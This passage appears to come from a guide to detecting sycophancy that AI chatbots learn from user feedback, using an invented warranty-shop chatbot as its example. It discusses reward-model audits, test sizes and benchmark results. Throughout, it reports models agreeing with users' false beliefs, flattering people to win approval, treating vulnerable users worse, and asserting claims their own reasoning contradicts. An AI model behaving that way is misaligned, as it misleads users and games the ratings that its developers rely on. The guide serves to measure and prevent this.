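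Bensal and colleagues report that sycophancy fell when the memory system also read the assistant's side of the conversation, or when it stored a summary of the whole exchange. They report that it still recalled facts as well as before. The conversations were synthetic. Moral beliefs are also harder than scientific ones to separate from preferences that the user would want the assistant to remember.

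The shop could apply this to its own records. Saved claims about the world should keep their source and any correction. For example, the note "the customer believed on 3 May that the warranty covers water damage, and the terms exclude it" is safe and more useful than "the customer's warranty covers water damage", which is dangerous to save. Customers can also invent a past agreement, such as by writing "you confirmed last week that I'm covered". *OP-Bench* (2026) tests for this separately, with questions about plausible memories that the assistant never stored.

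Bhattacharjee and colleagues compare answers given with the user's own profile, a very different person's profile and no profile. A developer can use the same comparison to find out whether a harmful change comes from the stored facts or just from having a profile. One practical advantage of memory over training is that a user or developer can delete a bad note at once. But if the same product also trains on its users' ratings, the notes give its model the kind of cue that the model in the simulated therapy sessions used to recognise vulnerable users.

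### The EU's rule on systems that keep learning

Article 15(4) of the EU AI Act covers such feedback loops in high-risk AI systems that continue to learn after release. Providers must develop these systems to eliminate, or reduce as far as possible, the risk that biased outputs influence the input for future operations. They must also address any remaining loops with appropriate mitigation measures. The article doesn't set a numerical limit or prescribe a method.

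The duty was due to apply from August 2026, but amendments that entered into force on 27 July 2026 postponed it. According to The National Law Review's *EU Digital Omnibus on AI Enters Into Force* (2026), the new dates for high-risk systems are 2 December 2027 for uses listed in the Act, such as hiring and credit scoring, and 2 August 2028 for AI in products already covered by EU safety law, such as medical devices. A warranty chatbot or a code editor would not normally count as high-risk. It is also unclear whether an assistant that only saves notes "continues to learn" in the Act's sense, although its outputs can influence its later inputs.

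The provider of a hiring system, for example, would have to prevent the system's ranking mistakes from reinforcing themselves. Suppose the system ranks 200 applicants, a recruiter reads the first 20 and invites five, and the system trains on those invitations. If it counts the 180 unread applicants as rejected, any group that it wrongly ranked low will look unsuitable in the new data and rank even lower next time. The provider could leave unread applicants out of the training data, but the system would then learn nothing about the people it had misjudged. It would be better to place a few randomly chosen applicants from lower down the list among the first 20, so that the recruiter's decisions can correct the ranking.

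## Testing whether the loop teaches the model to please

Developers build the reward model before they use it to train the policy, so they can check in advance whether training will favour agreement. Once training starts, they can test the policy itself.

### Auditing the reward model

Shapira and colleagues ran such an audit before their best-of-N test, using questions from SycophancyEval, a public test set that Sharma and colleagues built. In one question, the user asks whether muscle can turn into fat without exercise, and tentatively suggests that it can. The researchers had a language model write 128 answers to each prompt, 64 with instructions to support whatever the user believed and 64 with instructions to put factual accuracy first. One answer to the muscle question tells the user they are basically right, while another explains that people can lose muscle but that it doesn't become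 fat. The researchers then scored all the answers with public reward models and subtracted the corrections' average score from the agreeing answers' average.

Agreement scored higher on roughly 30 to 40% of the prompts. The share was slightly larger when the user challenged an earlier answer than when the user suggested an answer. It was similar for three reward models of about 0.4, 3 and 7 billion parameters, so a larger model didn't solve the problem. Random scores would favour agreement on about half of the prompts, so these reward models leaned towards the truth overall.

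The results for individual prompts are more useful than the overall share, because the sign of the reward gap predicted whether best-of-N selection would raise or lower agreement. The shop can use the same audit to find the topics where its reward model is wrong. If the model scores the agreeing answer higher on most questions about water damage but on few about cracked screens, the team needs more checked comparisons about water damage before it trains anything.

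A small gap may be due to chance. If the scores within each group of 64 have a standard deviation of 1, the gap has a standard error of about 0.18. A gap of 0.49 would then be clearly distinguishable from chance, but one of 0.1 would not.

The average gap predicts the direction of change only when optimisation pressure is weak. For stronger pressure, the team can calculate each group's average weight $e^{\beta r}$ at the β it plans to use, as Shapira and colleagues did for values of β from 1 to 100. At a β of 10, an answer gets 148 times the weight of one that scores 0.5 lower, so two or three of the 64 answers may determine the result, and someone should read them.

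The instructions can change an answer's style as well as its stance. A model told to support the user may write more warmly or hedge less, and Shapira and colleagues acknowledge that the gap they report may partly reflect a preference for that style. *Scaling Laws for Safety Probes* (2026) avoids this problem in its data for training classifiers to detect sycophancy. It puts the same reply, such as "Yes, that's right", after a true claim and after a false one, so the two examples differ only in whether the claim is true.

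Scores for different prompts aren't comparable, so a reward audit needs one more step. The shop could write a fixed "yes" reply and a fixed "no" reply of similar length and tone, and score both after each claim. A reward model that tracks the facts scores "yes" higher when the customer is right and "no" higher when the customer is wrong. If it scores "yes" higher in both cases, style can't easily explain the result, although the model may lack information about the warranty.

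### The same question with and without an opinion

The team should test the policy before the loop begins and at regular intervals during training. Yang and colleagues report that the open model SmolLM3 scored 76.6% before preference training and 74.2% after it on a test of social sycophancy, which includes validating users and accepting their framing. Someone who tested only the later version might blame preference training for a problem that it had slightly reduced.

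The shop already has two versions of each question, one where the customer is wrong about the warranty and one where the customer is right. It adds a neutral version, where the customer only asks whether the warranty covers water damage. The table gives invented accuracy figures for four versions of the chatbot.

| Version of the chatbot | Neutral question | Customer is wrong | Customer is right |
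|---|---|---|---|
| Before training | 90% | 70% | 95% |
| Learned to please | 90% | 50% | 98% |
| Learned to contradict | 90% | 88% | 70% |
| Lost knowledge | 70% | 52% | 80% |

The neutral questions alone would not reveal that one chatbot learned to please and another learned to contradict. On the questions where the customer is mistaken, the chatbot that learned to contradict would look like the best version. The chatbot that learned to please and the one that lost knowledge get almost the same result on those questions, and only the neutral questions distinguish them.

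To measure giving way, the team can take the facts a version gets right on the neutral question and count how many it gets wrong after the customer states a false belief. The team should count uncertain answers separately, because a test limited to initially correct answers would miss uncertain ones that become wrong. *Evaluating Sycophancy in Chinese Large Language Models on Factual Questions* (2026) did this with matched answers from three models. With reasoning switched on, a user's false belief turned 56.1% of Qwen's uncertain answers and 39.8% of Doubao's into wrong answers that matched the belief.

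A model may also accept a false claim because it relies on anything in its prompt, whoever said it. *Is Sycophancy a Form of In-Context Updating?* (2026) introduces two controls for this and applies them to four models from OpenAI and Anthropic. The first attributes the same wrong answer either to the user or to another source, and the second varies whether the user will see the reply.

The shop could replace "I think the warranty covers water damage" with "a forum post says the warranty covers water damage". If the chatbot accepts the claim equally often in both versions, it has a general problem with false claims, and a penalty for agreeing with customers would address only part of it. If it accepts the claim mainly when the customer will read the reply, a learned tendency to please is the more likely explanation.

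### Reading approval against correctness

At each interval, the team should also record how often people approve of the answers and how often the answers are correct. The second figure must come from someone or something outside the loop, such as the warranty specialist or later records of returns. Here is an invented training run:

| Training step | Customers approve | Specialist finds correct |
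|---|---|---|
| 0 | 60% | 80% |
| 500 | 66% | 84% |
| 1,000 | 71% | 84% |
| 1,500 | 75% | 79% |

Both measures rise up to step 500, so customers may be approving of better answers. From step 500 to step 1,000, only approval rises. After that, correctness falls while approval keeps rising, so the reward now favours something that reduces accuracy. If the specialist checks 400 answers at each step, the last fall of 5 points has a standard error of about 2.7 points and could still be due to chance. The team should check more answers before it discards the later version.

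The flat stretch in the middle has two possible explanations. Suppose that at step 500 customers approve 70% of the correct answers and 45% of the wrong ones, or 66% overall. By step 1,000, they might approve 76% of the correct answers and still 45% of the wrong ones, which would mean the chatbot has learned to explain correct answers better. Or they might approve 72% of the correct answers and 66% of the wrong ones, which would mean its errors have become more convincing. Overall approval is 71% in both cases, so the team has to calculate approval separately for correct and wrong answers. Wen and colleagues found the second, harmful pattern in all three of their training runs.

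People can also give similar ratings to models that differ widely in accuracy. *Mind the Accuracy-Approval Gap* gave GPT-5.4-mini four sets of instructions and tested each version on factual questions while a simulated user argued for a wrong answer. Accuracy was 81.9% when the instructions put accuracy first, 59.6% with no special instructions and 8.7% when they called for agreement and validation. About 400 people then discussed policy questions with one of the versions or got its feedback on their emails. They rated the accuracy-first version less respectful and less satisfying than the other three. Their ratings of the version with no special instructions and the most agreeable version did not differ significantly.

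Each version had only about 50 raters per task, so the study could have missed a modest difference. The raters also never saw the factual questions. The accurate version got lower ratings, but it doesn't seem to have helped less, since an AI grader found no significant difference in the quality of the final emails. A team that saw only the ratings would have had a reason to drop the accurate version and no warning about the most agreeable one.

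### How many prompts the test needs

Suppose the chatbot agreed with customers' false beliefs 30% of the time before training, and the team wants to detect a rise to 35%. It accepts a 5% risk of a false alarm when nothing has changed and wants an 80% chance of detecting the rise if it is real. If each version answers its own independent sample of prompts, the number needed per version is

$$n = \frac{(1.96 + 0.84)^2\,\big[0.30(0.70) + 0.35(0.65)\big]}{(0.35 - 0.30)^2} \approx 1{,}400$$

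The 1.96 comes from the 5% risk and the 0.84 from the 80% chance. The size of the change has the largest effect on the number of prompts needed, because the formula squares it. Detecting a rise from 30% to 40% takes about 350 prompts per version, while a rise from 30% to 32% takes about 8,400. A test of 100 prompts will therefore miss most changes that a single training run is likely to cause, so a team shouldn't be reassured if such a test finds "no significant difference".

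Giving both versions the same prompts reduces the number of prompts needed. Suppose the new version switches from correcting the customer to agreeing on 10% of the prompts and switches the other way on 5%, which is again a net rise of 5 points. Only the prompts where the versions differ provide evidence of a change, and about 470 prompts are then enough.

Rewording the same few questions doesn't help much. If the shop writes 70 versions of each of 20 questions, it has 1,400 prompts, but the chatbot will tend to get all the versions of a question right or all of them wrong. If the correlation between answers to versions of the same question is 0.2, the 1,400 prompts give about as much information about the rate of agreement as 95 independent ones.

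### Harm that an average hides

Even a large test can miss harm to a small group. If 2% of users belong to the group and the model treats them badly in half of their conversations, the overall rate of harm rises by 0.02 × 0.5, or one percentage point. If the judge already marks 5% of all conversations as harmful, some of them wrongly, detecting a rise to 6% takes about 8,200 conversations per version. In a separate test of twenty conversations with members of the group, about ten would be harmful, so the problem would be easy to see.

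The team therefore has to write test conversations for the groups it worries about, such as people who describe an addiction or say they rely on the chatbot for every decision. Williams and colleagues' experiments included simulated users like these, who are a useful model because the trained chatbot behaved well with nearly everyone else. In some conversations, the simulated user should reveal their situation gradually, since real users rarely announce it.

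Testing more groups makes a false alarm more likely. If nothing is wrong and the team tests 20 independent groups, each with a 5% risk of a false alarm, the chance of at least one is 64%. The team can rerun the test with new conversations for any group with an alarm before deciding whether the result meets its rule for blocking a release.

### Choosing what to measure

These calculations work only if the team knows which replies to count. *What Counts as AI Sycophancy?* (Ye, Ibrahim and colleagues, 2026) surveyed 106 researchers who had published on sycophancy or related subjects. While 94.3% agreed that sycophancy is a significant problem in current AI systems, the researchers differed widely when they rated 24 kinds of behaviour from −3 (highly non-sycophantic) to +3 (highly sycophantic). The reliability of a single expert's rating was only 0.18, where 1 would mean that all experts gave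 the same ratings.

The experts gave their highest average sycophancy rating to dropping a correct answer after the user objects. They also counted selectively presenting evidence that favours the user's opinion as sycophancy. They agreed less about how a model treats the user as a person. Unwarranted praise scored 1.74 on average, but a deferential tone scored only 0.21. Of the experts, 88.7% named preference training as the primary cause of sycophancy, but Yang and colleagues found that most of the sycophancy in their models was present before that stage.

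Existing tests cover these behaviours unevenly. Of the 70 papers that Ye and colleagues reviewed, 44 dealt with open agreement with a user's factual or logical errors, and only one with implicit deference to the user's abilities or status. The choice of test can reverse a model's ranking. Gemini was the most sycophantic model tested on SycEval, which challenges a model's factual answers, but the least sycophantic on ELEPHANT, which measures social sycophancy. *Sycophancy Through a Five-Level AI Response Validation Framework* (2026) also used personal and work conflicts, but it ranked Gemini 3.1 Pro among the most sycophantic models and Claude Sonnet 4.6 last.

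The same applies to changes during training. In Yang and colleagues' tests, preference training made Tülu 3 agree with users' opinions 7.2 percentage points more often but give in to factual objections 5.8 points less often. A developer could truthfully report either result as the effect on "sycophancy".

It is therefore better to start with the harm that matters for the product and identify the behaviour that causes it. For the warranty chatbot, that behaviour is agreeing with false beliefs about the warranty terms. A companion app also needs a measure of how often the model endorses harmful plans. Each behaviour should have its own score, because in a single total a fall in one could hide a rise in another.

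If people judge the replies, they need a written definition with examples. The experts in the survey had no common definition, and at the reliability found there, the average of five experts' ratings would have a reliability of only about 0.53. It would take about 20 experts to pass 0.8. Reviewers should agree far more often on narrower questions, such as whether the reply accepted a claim that the terms contradict.

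A public test can also become too easy. *Narration-of-Thought* (2026) ran three kinds of SycophancyEval question on four recent models under different prompting methods, and found no sycophancy in 22 of 24 combinations. It attributes the zeros to the test being too easy for these models. With about 30 replies per combination, a true rate of almost 10% could also produce a zero. One kind of question tested whether the models repeat users' opinions, but on a different test of opinions in *Mind the Accuracy-Approval Gap*, GPT-5.4-mini, a close relative of one of the four models, sided with users' views 71.7% of the time.

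### How leading models perform

The most useful recent benchmark, *FIGS* (Pulipaka, Binkyte and colleagues, 2026), separates sycophancy from warmth. A language model plays the user in 500 scenarios, each with five messages and five replies, and adapts to what the tested model says. Another language model then judges the whole conversation. In one scenario, a worried employee presses the tested model to help manipulate data from an A/B test. The main score is for sycophancy in 390 scenarios and for coldness in the other 110. Coldness covers ignoring or distorting what users say about their feelings and situation, or overriding their choices.

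The table gives the share of the 390 scenarios in which a model was sycophantic. The balanced prompt told models to hold their position under pressure but to respond warmly to what the user had shared.

| Model | Ordinary prompt | Balanced prompt |
|---|---|---|
| Grok 4.6 | 26.2% | Not tested |
| GPT-6 Astra | 27.4% | 8.2% |
| DeepSeek V4.1 Flash | 42.3% | 18.7% |
| GLM 5.3 | 55.1% | 28.2% |
| Gemini 3.8 Flash | 64.4% | 24.9% |

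Five of the eight models in the study failed roughly half of the scenarios or more. Grok's lead over Astra is about five scenarios, and repeating the test moved results by 3 to 5 points, so the two are effectively tied. Grok was also the coldest model with the ordinary prompt, failing 26.4% of the coldness scenarios, and no other model failed more than 5.5%.

An instruction to put accuracy first reduced sycophancy further than the balanced prompt did, to 3.1% for Astra and 7.4% for Gemini. But it raised Astra's failures for coldness from 0.9% to 15.5% and Gemini's from 5.5% to 41.8%. A test of sycophancy alone would have missed this increase. The balanced prompt did not increase coldness in any of the four models, but the researchers had tuned it to their own scoring rules.

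The percentages don't estimate how often these models flatter people in everyday use. Pulipaka and colleagues wrote two versions of each scenario and preferred the one that DeepSeek V4.1 Flash failed, which makes the test harder and probably puts that model at a disadvantage. They advise against using their judge as a reward or a filter for training data, because a model would learn to satisfy the judge's reading of the rules.

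About 94% of the sycophancy failures the judge cited came after the model's first reply, so single-question tests miss most of them. In *SPINE*, Tang, Wei and colleagues (2026) extended the pressure to 25 turns. Their simulated user holds a false belief, never concedes and brings a new argument each time. They tested 100 questions that assume a false fact and 100 that assume a stereotype, and counted how often the model ended up asserting the user's claim.

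| Model | False fact, within 5 turns | False fact, within 25 turns | Stereotype, within 5 turns | Stereotype, within 25 turns |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.6 Terra | 25% | 65% | 0% | 20% |
| Claude Sonnet 5 | 42% | 74% | 9% | 21% |
| DeepSeek V4 Pro | 50% | 92% | 30% | 55% |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 51% | 97% | 41% | 62% |

The figures for false facts include the 2 to 8% of questions on which a model never stated the right answer in its first reply. Claude Sonnet 5 also served as the judge, which may have affected its own result. When models whose reasoning the researchers could read gave way, the correct position still appeared in that reasoning in 50 to 89% of the replies analysed, so teaching such a model more facts would probably not help much.

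Few customers will argue about a warranty for 25 turns, so these rates apply to an extreme case. The shop can look up how long its conversations last when a customer objects, and test at both the usual length and the longest.

### Warning signs

| Warning sign | Likely cause | Next check |
|---|---|---|
| The reward model prefers "yes" whether or not the customer is right | Reviewers favoured agreement, or the reward model lacks the facts | Have a specialist recheck the comparisons on those topics |
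| Approval rises while correctness stays flat | Better explanations or more convincing errors | Calculate approval separately for correct and wrong answers |
| Approval rises while correctness falls | The reward favours something that costs accuracy | Pause training and read the highest-scoring wrong answers |
| Accuracy falls only when the customer is wrong | The model gives way to customers or to any claim in the prompt | Attribute the same claim to another source |
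| Accuracy falls only when the customer is right | The correction for sycophancy is too strong | Count how often customers are right in the training data |
| Sycophancy falls but customers call the replies dismissive | The model has become cold | Score warmth separately |
| The average is steady but one group complains more | The model treats that group differently | Test that group alone with new conversations |
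| The model scores zero on a public test | The test is too easy or too small | Use longer conversations and more prompts |
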